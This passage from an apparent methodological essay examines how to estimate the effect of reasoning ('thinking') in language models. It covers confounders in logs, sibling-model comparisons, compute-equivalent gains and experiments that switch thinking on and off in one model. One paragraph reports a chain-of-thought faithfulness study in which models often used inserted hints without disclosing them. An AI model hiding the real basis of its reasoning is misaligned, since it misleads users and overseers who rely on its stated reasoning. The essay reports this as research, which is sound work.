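Suppose, again with invented numbers, that thinking raises the success rate from 90% to 95% on easy problems and from 40% to 60% on hard ones. Half the problems are easy and half are hard. Users send 80% of the hard problems and 20% of the easy ones to the reasoning model, and the rest to the non-reasoning model. In the log, the reasoning model succeeds on 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67% of its problems, and the non-reasoning model on 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%. Thinking appears to lower the success rate by 13 points, although it helps on both kinds of problem. Selection makes reasoning look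 worse than it is here, whereas in leaderboard data it probably makes reasoning look better than it is.

Even without users, a model that thinks longer about harder questions will have worse results when it thinks longer, for the same reason. The riddle study has a small example involving the language the model thinks in. Grok 4 solved 49% of the riddles it thought about in English and 29% of those it thought about in Japanese, but the language was not assigned at random and may have depended on the riddle.

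*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) analyzes the case where some of the factors behind a user's choice of model are missing from the log. A reader who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and also rate its output more generously. A difficult codebase may affect both which assistant a programmer chooses and whether the assistant's patch works. Adjusting for the prompt text does not remove the influence of such hidden factors.

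Their solution combines two other sources of data. In a small experiment, the company assigns models to users at random and collects ratings. These ratings show how good a given output is for a given prompt, without any influence from who chose which model. The company then replays each candidate model on stored prompts to see what it would have written. For a prompt x and a model a, the expected result is

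q(x, a) = the average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that model a produces for x,

where r(x, m) is the average rating of output m for prompt x in the experiment. Averaging q over prompts gives the model's overall value. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that under their assumptions the experiment and the replay are sufficient to identify this value. The log isn't needed for that, however large it is. It can only make the estimates more precise, and of the six ways of using the data that they compared, none was best in every setting.

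Two of the assumptions need attention when one of the models is a reasoning model. The first is that the user's hidden state does not influence the output once the prompt and the model are fixed. This rules out long conversations where the user's replies affect later outputs. The second is that the choice of model affects the rating only through the output. A reasoning model can take much longer to respond, and a user who has waited a minute may rate the same answer lower than one who got it immediately. The waiting time therefore has to count as part of the output. If a replay stores only the final text, the estimate will be for a reasoning model that answers instantly.

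## Pairs of models from the same base: differences in training data

Comparing two models from the same base avoids most of the problems of comparing unrelated models. One developer makes both from the same pre-trained weights, so they usually share an architecture, a size and all of their pre-training data. In the earlier notation, researchers observe Y(1,1) and Y(0,0) for the same base model, so the selection term is zero. But r still stands for everything the developer did differently after pre-training, not just teaching the model to reason.

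DeepSeek built both DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on the same base, DeepSeek-V3-Base. V3's fine-tuning used about 1.5 million examples, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) lists five stages for R1. The company first applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which produced R1-Zero. It then fine-tuned on reasoning from R1-Zero and other sources, and applied reinforcement learning again. Next, it returned to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. A final round of reinforcement learning used more varied prompts and included safety training. R1's training also reused non-reasoning examples from V3's fine-tuning data, according to the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

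V3 and R1 therefore differ in their training questions, number of training steps, safety data and release dates, as well as in whether they reason before answering. If R1 refused harmful requests more often than V3, the difference in safety data could be the reason. Other developers' pairs have similar differences. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, describes separate fine-tuning, preference-tuning and reinforcement-learning stages for its Think and Instruct versions.

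Models from the same base can also differ in their chat templates, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message, and in their recommended settings. Alibaba's Qwen team includes the marker that opens the thinking in the template for one of its thinking models, so every reply starts in thinking mode. The team also recommends different sampling settings and output limits for its thinking and instruct models.

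When researchers estimate the effect of a developer's whole reasoning program, all these differences are part of the treatment, but they confound an estimate of what thinking adds.

### Medical benchmarks and the Ministral exception

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models in 71 configurations on 30 open medical benchmarks and ranked them by weighted mean win rate. Reasoning models usually had a higher win rate than their instruction-tuned siblings.

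The exception was Ministral, a family of small models from the French company Mistral. Its reasoning versions did worse than their instruct siblings on almost all datasets, sometimes by a large margin. Warner and colleagues list several possible reasons:

- The reasoning training made the models forget things they had known, or fitted them too closely to the training problems.
- The post-training data of the two versions diverged too much.
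- The reasoning versions had too little training.
- Something went wrong with the automatically checked rewards.

They add that the gap could also have another cause, and that medical benchmarks alone can't identify it. Forgetting would be a real effect of the reasoning training, whereas divergent data might only mean that the instruct versions had seen more medical questions, which has little to do with reasoning. Scores from intermediate checkpoints would help, because forgetting would appear as a decline during the reasoning training. The Ministral models probably share a recipe, so they count as roughly one exception, however many sizes the researchers tested.

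The prompts affect what these comparisons estimate. When a benchmark's prompt did not specify an output format, the researchers added an instruction to think step by step before answering. On those benchmarks the instruct models presumably reasoned in their visible answers, so the gap is closer to Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) than to Y(1,1) − Y(0,0). The gap would probably have been larger if the instruct models had answered immediately.

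A difference in reasoning can also confound a comparison meant to test something else. Baichuan-M2, a medical model, had a higher win rate than Qwen2.5-32B, the general model it was built on (0.552 against 0.500). But as Warner and colleagues point out, Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and the Qwen model is not, so we can't attribute the lead to medical training.

### What thinking models write

Models from the same base can also differ in how they reach their answers. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, collected 15,282 responses from 15 models on six benchmarks, three of which include images. They used GPT-4o to label each response for nine behaviors, including self-correction (revising an earlier step) and confidence calibration (expressing certainty that matches the strength of the reasoning). The table gives the percentage of responses with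 each behavior.

| Benchmark | Self-correction: thinking | Self-correction: comparison | Calibration: thinking | Calibration: comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VisualPuzzles | 50.6 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 24.5 |
| MathVista | 55.2 | 4.3 | 58.8 | 42.3 |
| MMMU | 48.7 | 5.2 | 43.9 | 35.1 |
| LogiQA2 | 21.5 | 3.3 | 47.4 | 46.5 |
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 12.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.5 | 7.1 | 40.9 | 46.7 |
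| Average | 45.9 | 7.9 | 45.9 | 43.8 |

The thinking models corrected themselves almost six times as often as the non-thinking models. Confidence calibration was about equal on average, but the thinking models were much better calibrated on MathVista and somewhat worse on VisualPuzzles and MMLU-Pro.

The calibration result is harder to interpret than the self-correction result, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labelled the responses. On the text benchmarks, it marked 84.7% of the correct responses as well calibrated and only 0.6% of the incorrect ones. A wrong answer expressed with doubt should also count as well calibrated, so the label seems to record mostly whether the answer was right. If so, similar calibration rates may just reflect similar accuracy, which on MMLU-Pro was 51.4% for the thinking models and 51.5% for the others. Nyandwi and colleagues respond that on the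 text benchmarks GPT-4o marked only 3.4% of lucky guesses as well calibrated. That is some evidence that the label also depends on the quality of the reasoning, but GPT-4o itself decided which answers were lucky guesses.

The 15 models come from seven families, but only four families provide matched pairs, for a total of five pairs. GLM-4.1V and a distilled DeepSeek model have no matched partner, and the Nemotron comparison is between a reasoning model and an untuned base model. The results are similar for the five pairs alone. The researchers don't claim that any pair differs by a single training stage, and some pairs also ran at different settings. For example, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B ran at a temperature (the amount of randomness in sampling) of 1.0 with a limit of 40,960 tokens, while the non-thinking version ran at 0.7 with a limit of 16,384. These differences seem too small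 to explain a sixfold difference in self-correction, and the two Olmo models ran at identical settings.

Nyandwi and colleagues also tested the two versions of Olmo 3 7B after fine-tuning on examples but before preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Self-correction already appeared in 34.5% of the Think version's responses and 1.0% of the Instruct version's, so reinforcement learning is not necessary for the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause is the long reasoning in the examples or the choice of questions. Separating the two would require training on matched data.

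### Epoch AI's compute-equivalent gain

Gaps in percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks, because five points may be easy to gain on one test and hard on another. In August 2025 Epoch AI therefore converted the gaps between models supposedly built from the same base into compute-equivalent gains. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the non-reasoning model's pre-training compute would have to grow for it to match the reasoning model's score.

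The calculation starts with the scores and pre-training compute of several models from one company, to which Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve. A simple version of such a curve is

logit(s) = a + b × log₁₀(C),

where s is the score as a fraction, C is the compute, and logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)). The next step is to find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. Dividing this by the compute of the non-reasoning model gives the gain. If the non-reasoning model lies on the curve, with score s₀, and the reasoning model scores s₁, then

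log₁₀(gain) = [logit(s₁) − logit(s₀)] / b.

Suppose the two models score 50% and 75%, which are logits of 0 and 1.1. The gain is then 10 times if b = 1.1, but 100 times if b = 0.55. Halving the slope squares the gain, so the estimate can be far off when only a few models determine the slope. Epoch AI did not attempt this calculation for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok families because it had too few data points to fit a good curve.

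On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain for OpenAI's o1 over GPT-4o was about 9 times. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it examined took less than 20% more compute to train than their non-reasoning counterparts, so this would be a very large improvement for so little extra compute. Estimates of the gain from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

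Thinking can be turned on or off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which allowed Epoch AI to divide the gain into two factors. The first is the gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 with thinking off, which compares Y(1,0) with Y(0,0). The second is the gain from turning thinking on, which compares Y(1,1) with Y(1,0). The two contributed about equally. Because the factors multiply, an even split of a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 each.

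The thinking factor is more reliable because it compares the same weights with thinking on and off, although it depends on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. The training factor assumes that Claude 3.7 is Claude 3.5 plus reasoning training. Epoch AI considers this plausible because Anthropic described Claude 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5. But an upgrade could also include new pre-training data or better instruction tuning, and the calculation would attribute their benefits to reasoning training. Claude 3.7 with thinking off also wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the training factor may come from longer visible reasoning.

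The OpenAI estimates depend on similar guesses. Epoch AI calls GPT-4o the likely predecessor of o1, and thinks o3 may have come from either GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. If the real predecessor was better than GPT-4o, the estimated gain is too large.

Progress in pre-training methods biases the estimate in the other direction. A company's later models are usually trained with both more compute and better methods. A curve fitted to compute alone attributes the whole improvement to compute, which makes the slope b too steep and the estimated gain too small. Epoch AI describes its estimates as highly uncertain, but considers them fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks.

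### A control that learned from a reasoning model

Even with enough data, V3 and R1 would have been a poor pair for this calculation, because V3 was trained on reasoning-model output. Models derived from internal versions of R1 generated the reasoning examples for V3's fine-tuning. V3 came out before R1, but according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek already had a version of R1 based on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5.

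The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two versions of DeepSeek-V2.5, one fine-tuned on short reasoning and the other on data distilled from R1, a reasoning model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the version trained on R1 data scored 83.2%, compared with 74.6% for the other, but its responses averaged 1,510 tokens rather than 769. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, it scored 37.4% compared with 31.1%, with responses only 9% longer, so learning from a reasoning model can improve a model's answers without making them much longer.

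Because V3 is a partly treated control, comparing R1 with it underestimates the effect of reasoning training. If V3 benefited as much as V2.5 did, the gap on MATH-500 would be 8.6 points too small. The actual bias may be smaller, since V3 scored 90.2% on that test and had less room to improve. This bias is in the opposite direction to the selection bias in comparisons of unrelated models, which usually makes reasoning look better than it is. V3 is still a reasonable control for someone choosing between R1 and V3, because that person would get V3 as DeepSeek released it.

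### Mistaken and indirect lineages

In other comparisons, the two models are not closely related. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning and three non-reasoning models on 200 inferences, some of which are valid in textbook logic but sound wrong in ordinary conversation, or the reverse. In standard deontic logic, for example, an obligation to tell the truth implies an obligation to tell the truth or lie, which hardly anyone would accept. Where logic and everyday judgment differed, the reasoning models tended to follow logic. Non-reasoning models prompted to reason step by step were often closer to everyday judgment, and Ozeki and colleagues report this even among models from the same base.

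They name two such pairs. One is the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3.1 32B, and the other is an 80-billion-parameter thinking model and a 30-billion-parameter instruct model from Qwen. Qwen's model cards show that its two models can't share a base. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks (experts) for each token, but the 80B model has 512 experts and the 30B model has 128. The 80B model also has a different attention mechanism and its own base model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Base. There is an instruct version of the 80B model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, for which Qwen lists the same size, number of layers and 15 trillion tokens of pre-training.

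It is also unclear which thinking model the researchers ran. They call it qwen3-80b-a3b-thinking-2507, but the developer's 80B model has no 2507 suffix, which seems to refer to July 2025. NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking* (2025) gives the 80B model's release date as September 11, 2025. A sample response in the paper comes from qwen3-30b-a3b-thinking-2507, which would be the right match for the 30B instruct model. If the researchers used that model throughout, the pair is sound and only its description is wrong. Otherwise, their claim about models from the same base depends on the Olmo pair, whose Instruct version answered "undetermined" up to 95% of the time.

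Even with the right family and size, researchers may have a choice of controls. The cards give scores for the 30B thinking model from July 2025 and for two possible controls, the original 30B hybrid model with thinking off and the later Instruct release:

| Test | Thinking model | Original, thinking off | Gap | Later Instruct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 85.0 | 21.6 | 63.4 | 61.3 | 23.7 |
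| GPQA (science) | 73.4 | 54.8 | 18.6 | 70.4 | 3.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 66.0 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 43.2 | 22.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (open-ended requests) | 56.0 | 24.8 | 31.2 | 69.0 | −13.0 |

The choice of control changes every gap and reverses the sign of the last one. The original model is an older release, so the larger gaps partly reflect several months of post-training improvements. The later Instruct release is closer in date, but it may have learned to reason at length in its visible answers, as its 4B counterpart did. Neither control isolates the effect of thinking, and a study that reports only one gap should justify its choice of control.

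In some pairs, an intermediate model sits between the shared base and the reasoning model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from other companies by fine-tuning them on R1's outputs. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the versions built on Qwen2.5 learned from about 800,000 examples. The 1.5B and 7B versions started from Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained further on about a trillion tokens of mathematical data, as Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stands to Reason*. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes these two, like the 14B and 32B versions, only as Qwen2.5-based.

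Phelps and colleagues tested whether these distilled models could tell idiomatic uses of an expression from literal ones, and they included the intermediate models. They scored each model by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each category and averages over the categories. These are the averages over the four datasets for the 7B models:

| 7B model | Average macro F1 |
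| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 0.62 |

The mathematical training lowered the score by 0.27, and the distillation then raised it by about 0.10. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore make reasoning training appear to lower the score by 0.17 instead of raising it. The 14B, 32B and 70B distillations had no intermediate mathematical model, and they beat their starting models by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. Even these pairs are not siblings in the strict sense, because DeepSeek did the reasoning training on models that Alibaba and Meta had built.

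Anthropic's 2025 study of chain-of-thought faithfulness had both the uncertain-lineage problem and the partly treated control. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that the researchers inserted hints into test questions and checked whether the models mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 as non-reasoning counterparts and found the reasoning models more faithful.

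Claude 3.7 may differ from Claude 3.5 in more than reasoning training. Claude 3.7 with thinking turned off would have been a cleaner control. V3 had learned from R1-type models through distillation, which could have made it explain itself more like R1 and so made the gap between the two too small. The disclosure rate, like the hallucination rate, has a different denominator for each model, because it covers only the cases where that model used a hint. The more important finding is that disclosure rates are low, and it doesn't depend on any of these comparisons.

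### Training on the test task

Models from the same base can also differ in how much their training resembled the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt distinguished training on the test task from leakage, where the test questions themselves are in the training data. Training on the test task means using knowledge of the benchmark to choose training data, for example by including many multiple-choice questions or school mathematics problems. This isn't cheating, but it affects comparisons. Newer models did better than older ones with the same pre-training compute on two popular benchmarks, but most of that advantage disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task data.

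That work predates reasoning models, but the problem may be worse for them, because reasoning training consists largely of mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and many benchmarks contain similar problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an instruct model scores 40% on a mathematics test. Training on similar problems would add 15 points with or without thinking, and thinking would add another 10. If only the reasoning sibling had this training, it would score 65%, and thinking would account for 10 points of the 25-point gap.

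Training both models on the same practice examples before testing them would remove the 15 points, but it is hard to do without changing what makes the models different. Examples with only short answers may cause the reasoning model to stop reasoning at length, while examples with long solutions start to turn the instruct model into a reasoning model.

Epoch AI's results by benchmark are consistent with an effect of practice. It averaged the scores of reasoning models and of their non-reasoning counterparts on each benchmark. The reasoning models' average was essentially no higher on about 10% of the benchmarks, and more than 5 points higher on most of the others. Reasoning models did far better on a mock mathematics competition, but barely better at guessing where a photo was taken or at creative writing. Epoch AI suggests that mathematics is easier to train for because a program can check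 the answers, and that companies have put a lot of effort into it. But thinking itself may also help more with mathematics than with recognizing a landscape, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of the improvement is due to practice.

Eight of the medical suite's 30 benchmarks come with public training questions, which Warner and colleagues packaged for use in reinforcement learning. If companies use such questions mainly in reasoning training, the score gap between sibling models should be larger on those eight benchmarks than on the other 22. This check would be rough, because the two sets contain different kinds of tasks, but it requires no new training.

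The effect of leaked test questions depends on when they entered the training data. If they were in the pre-training data, both siblings saw them, but the leak could still widen the gap between the two. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when given the first 60% of the text of MATH-500 problems, completed more than half of them word for word. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning could improve Qwen models on this test even when the rewards were random. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Wu and colleagues found that only correct rewards produced consistent gains. Post-training may therefore help a model retrieve answers it has memorized. DeepSeek's 7B distillation started from the same Qwen model, so its MATH-500 results deserve particular caution.

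Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, and *DeepSeek-R1* mentions doing this for V3-Base. But removing copies of the questions can leave similar ones for the model to train on. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* warns that optimizing for a fixed set of benchmarks can give a misleading impression of what a model can do.

Another safeguard is to use test questions whose answers were not public when the developer trained the model. DICE, one of the four idiom datasets, was chosen partly for this reason. The three larger distilled models beat their starting models by an average of 0.03 on DICE and 0.02 on the three older datasets. If leaked answers explained the gains, the gain on DICE should have been smaller. However, the idiomatic sentences in DICE came from MAGPIE, one of the older datasets, so the models could have seen many of them before, which weakens this evidence.

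## Experiments that switch thinking on and off in one model

Two models from the same base can still differ in their post-training, as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 do. Researchers can remove this difference by running one model twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. Both runs use the same weights, so the model's developer, size, release date and training data cannot explain a difference between the runs, even if the developer has never documented them.

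The design estimates Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), how much thinking adds in a model trained to reason. The estimate applies to the model, thinking setting and questions in the experiment. It doesn't show the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training in both runs. The effect of thinking can also differ between model families, even though family is no longer a confounder, so an average over several switchable models applies only to those models.

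Researchers can also compare the two runs question by question. Suppose a model answers n questions in both settings, getting b of them right only with thinking on and c right only with thinking off. Accuracy changes by (b − c)/n, while the share of questions whose result changes is (b + c)/n. If b = 12 and c = 10 out of 100, accuracy rises by only 2 points, although 22 results changed. The standard error is about 4.7 points. If each setting were instead tested on an unrelated set of 100 questions, with accuracy near 50%, the standard error would be about 7.1 points.

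### Moral judgments in five model families

When questions have no agreed correct answer, researchers can count how often the answer changes between thinking settings. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. Each model judged each scenario three times per setting, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also named the ethical framework behind each verdict, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties).

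| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdicts changed | Framework labels changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some verdicts would change even between two runs at the same setting. A model's three answers at a single setting disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Majority voting reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. If a model calls an act permissible 80% of the time, two majority votes, each over three answers, will differ about 19% of the time. The 1% rates are therefore little evidence that thinking changed anything, and the higher rates probably include a few verdicts that changed by chance.

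The amount of thinking varied 80-fold between families, which makes the flip rates hard to compare. Write F(d) for the share of verdicts a model changes when it thinks for d tokens. The difference between Qwen and Claude is then

F_Qwen(2,639) − F_Claude(33) = [F_Qwen(2,639) − F_Qwen(33)] + [F_Qwen(33) − F_Claude(33)].

The first bracket is the effect of Qwen's longer thinking, and the second is the difference between the models at the same length. Nobody measured F_Qwen(33), so we can't tell how much each contributes. Length alone does not explain the pattern, because Gemini used six times as many thinking tokens as GPT-5.5 but changed fewer verdicts.

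Differences between model families in how much they think don't matter for a comparison within one family, because the amount of thinking that a setting produces is part of the treatment. Turning thinking on changed 9% of Qwen's verdicts, and that result doesn't depend on how much the other models thought.

Claude's average of 33 tokens, with a standard deviation of 45, suggests that it hardly thought on many scenarios. When the outcome is accuracy, the standard correction for this is to divide the overall gain by the share of questions on which the model thought. Suppose that turning thinking on raises accuracy by 3 points but the model thinks on only 30% of the questions. If the switch changes nothing on the other 70%, the gain on the questions where the model did think is 3/0.3 = 10 points. Economists use the same calculation for trials in which only some people take up the treatment.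 It fails if the switch affects answers other than through thinking.

Madur also looked at the 21 scenarios on which the models disagreed with thinking off. On these, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 when thinking was on. We should expect some of that rise even without thinking, because disagreements that came from sampling noise tend to disappear on a second run. Thinking also introduced disagreement on four of the 79 scenarios where the models had been unanimous. Over all 100 scenarios, a standard measure of agreement rose only from 0.78 to 0.79.

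### Effects that differ by task

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, tested hallucination in simulated worlds where a program tracks the true state and can automatically detect false claims. One set of worlds is small grid maps with objects, doors, fires and floods. Perceptual questions are about what the model can currently observe. Causal questions are about what will happen next, such as which tiles will still be passable once a flood has spread. Another set uses chess positions, where causal questions are about the board after one or two hypothetical moves. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

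| Questions | Sonnet 4.6, off | Sonnet 4.6, on | Opus 4.6, off | Opus 4.6, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, perceptual | 2.8 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Grid, causal | 19.7 | 24.0 | 20.1 | 25.2 |
| Grid, all | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Chess, perceptual | 33.3 | 10.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Chess, causal | 49.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Chess, all | 39.7 | 19.8 | 33.3 | 24.7 |

In the grid worlds, thinking lowered perceptual errors and raised causal ones in both Claude models. These changes largely offset each other, so the overall error rates rose by only half a point. Liu and colleagues suggest that careful reading helps with perceptual questions, whereas thinking longer about the future gives a model more opportunities to invent plausible intermediate states.

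Thinking slightly lowered causal errors in chess, whereas it should have raised them if this explanation held generally. In a third set of tasks, about long logs of computer commands, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% at the highest setting, and every type of question improved. The harmful effect may therefore depend on something particular to the grid worlds. Their harder causal levels contain notice boards with false information, and on one level Opus 4.6 made more errors even with an accurate board (42.0%) than with no board (28.4%). Perhaps longer thinking gives the text on the boards more influence. Comparing the effect of thinking on levels with and without a board would test this.

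In *SyntaxBench*, whether thinking helped Qwen3.6-27B judge if a string was a palindrome depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. Thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% with no examples, but lowered it from 89.9% to 81.9% with one example and from 95.2% to 88.6% with four.

The loss with four examples came from the model rejecting real palindromes. It recognized about 91% of palindromes with thinking off and 77% with thinking on. The published statistics imply that, of 800 strings, the model got 55 right only with thinking off and 2 right only with thinking on, which chance can't plausibly explain. The examples show answers without any thinking, which may have disrupted the model's usual way of checking a string. The other model that *SyntaxBench* ran in both modes, Gemma4-31B, had almost the same accuracy with and without thinking on the four easiest tasks.

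A weakness can also appear in both modes. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed models a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source reports a confidence interval that is impossibly narrow for its sample. With 2,400 customers and a retention rate of 75%, a 95% interval should be about 3.5 percentage points wide, but the source's is 0.06 points wide.

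They measured each source's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (this source's figure − average of the other sources),

which is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows this source. When the source disagreed with all the others, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of its method increased its influence by 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. Yet when Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the impossible interval on its own, it identified the flaw every time.

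The weakness appeared with reasoning enabled and disabled, so thinking neither causes nor eliminates it, though the weakness may be more common in one mode. The models' thinking gives some idea of why it doesn't help more. Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in only 15% of the customer-retention cases, and it still endorsed the source in 65% of the cases where it did.

### Paired and unpaired comparisons in the same study

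Users often sample several answers from a model and take the most common one, a method called self-consistency. It works best if wrong answers are scattered, because then they rarely outvote the correct one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how scattered they are with a collision index. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, the index is

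C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

with the sum taken over the different wrong answers. This is the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same. For the wrong answers 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9, it is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3.

Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, sampling eight answers per problem on five benchmarks. The index was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons, by 0.035 to 0.431. For the 32B model on MATH-500, for example, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487.

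The comparison isn't entirely fair, even with the same weights, because the index covers only problems with at least two wrong answers, and thinking reduces the number of these. For the 8B model on MATH-500, 117 problems qualified with thinking off and only 25 with thinking on. The 25 may be unusually misleading problems that each tend to produce one particular wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that qualified in both settings. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, but the other nine all agreed.

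The study also compares four reasoning models with four non-reasoning models. The reasoning group consists of the two Qwen models with thinking on and two Olmo-3-Think models. The other group consists of the Qwen models with thinking off and two Gemma-3 models. Matching every model in one group with every model in the other gives 16 comparisons per benchmark:

| Design | Comparisons in which the reasoning model's errors were more concentrated |
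| --- | --- |
| Same weights, five benchmarks | 10 of 10 |
| Same weights, problems that qualified in both settings | 9 of 9 |
| Four models against four, MATH-500 | 16 of 16 |
| Four models against four, GPQA Diamond | 14 of 16 |
| Four models against four, MMLU-Pro | 14 of 16 |

All four exceptions compare a Gemma-3 model with an Olmo-3-Think model. These models come from different developers, so their errors could differ for many reasons besides thinking. The exceptions therefore don't show that thinking had no effect in Olmo. Testing for an effect would require running the Olmo models with thinking off.

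With four models in each group, perfect separation would occur by chance 1 time in 70, so the unpaired design can't provide much stronger evidence than it did on MATH-500. Ten matching results from independent comparisons would occur by chance 1 time in 1,024, but these ten come from only two models, both Qwen3, and Althoubi notes that they are not fully independent. The same-weights results are good evidence about Qwen3. The eight-model comparison covers more families but can't isolate the effect of thinking.

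Either design can also mislead if the outcome has a ceiling. Taking the most common of eight answers on MATH-500 raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the non-reasoning models. But the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time, so they had less room to improve. Both groups' error rates fell by about a quarter.

### Effort levels and thinking budgets as doses

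Graded settings let researchers look for a dose-response relationship, in which the result changes steadily as thinking increases. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs on eight tasks, implemented each one and measured how it affected the program's score. Five models then predicted the new scores from a description of the change and its code.

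The main measure is R², the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the actual results explain. R² rose between the lowest and highest effort levels from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It barely changed for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which reached only 0.13 and 0.18 at their highest effort levels.

Under a simple statistical model in the paper, the change that a language model ranks first achieves on average √R² of the gain from the best available change. For Opus 5.5, higher effort would raise this share from 59% to 70%. The lowest and highest effort levels used the same proposals, so the overlap between their error bars is a weak test of the difference. The increase itself was clearly above zero for GPT-6 Astra and nearly so for Opus 5.5.

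Bansal and colleagues conclude that additional reasoning helps only the strongest models. Each increase is measured within one model, using the same weights, but the contrast between strong and weak models again compares unrelated models. The three models that improved come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two that didn't improve come from other companies. The models may differ in how much extra thinking each effort level produces, as well as in how well they use it.

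A model that always thinks, such as Opus 5.5, can only be tested down to low effort. We can't safely extrapolate the trend from there to no thinking, because the first few hundred tokens of thinking may have a different effect from later ones. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found an example in how models interpret ordinary words. People who hear "some boys play" usually infer that not all of them do (the pragmatic reading), although the sentence is literally true even if all of them play. Similarly, the pragmatic reading of "or" is "not both". The table shows how thinking changed the share of pragmatic readings in Qwen3-8B, in percentage points relative to thinking off.

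| Thinking allowed | "Some" | "Or" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Until the model stops | −28.2 | −36.4 |

Two studies of the same weights, one allowing 128 tokens and the other 1,024, would correctly report opposite effects of thinking. Similarly, when the researchers cut the model's full-length thinking at successive points and asked for an answer, the model often favored the pragmatic reading early on and rejected it later.

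The direction of the effect also depends on the model. Thinking made readings of "some" or "or" more literal in 30 of 40 open models and less literal in 4. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turning thinking on raised pragmatic readings of "some" by 8.9 points.

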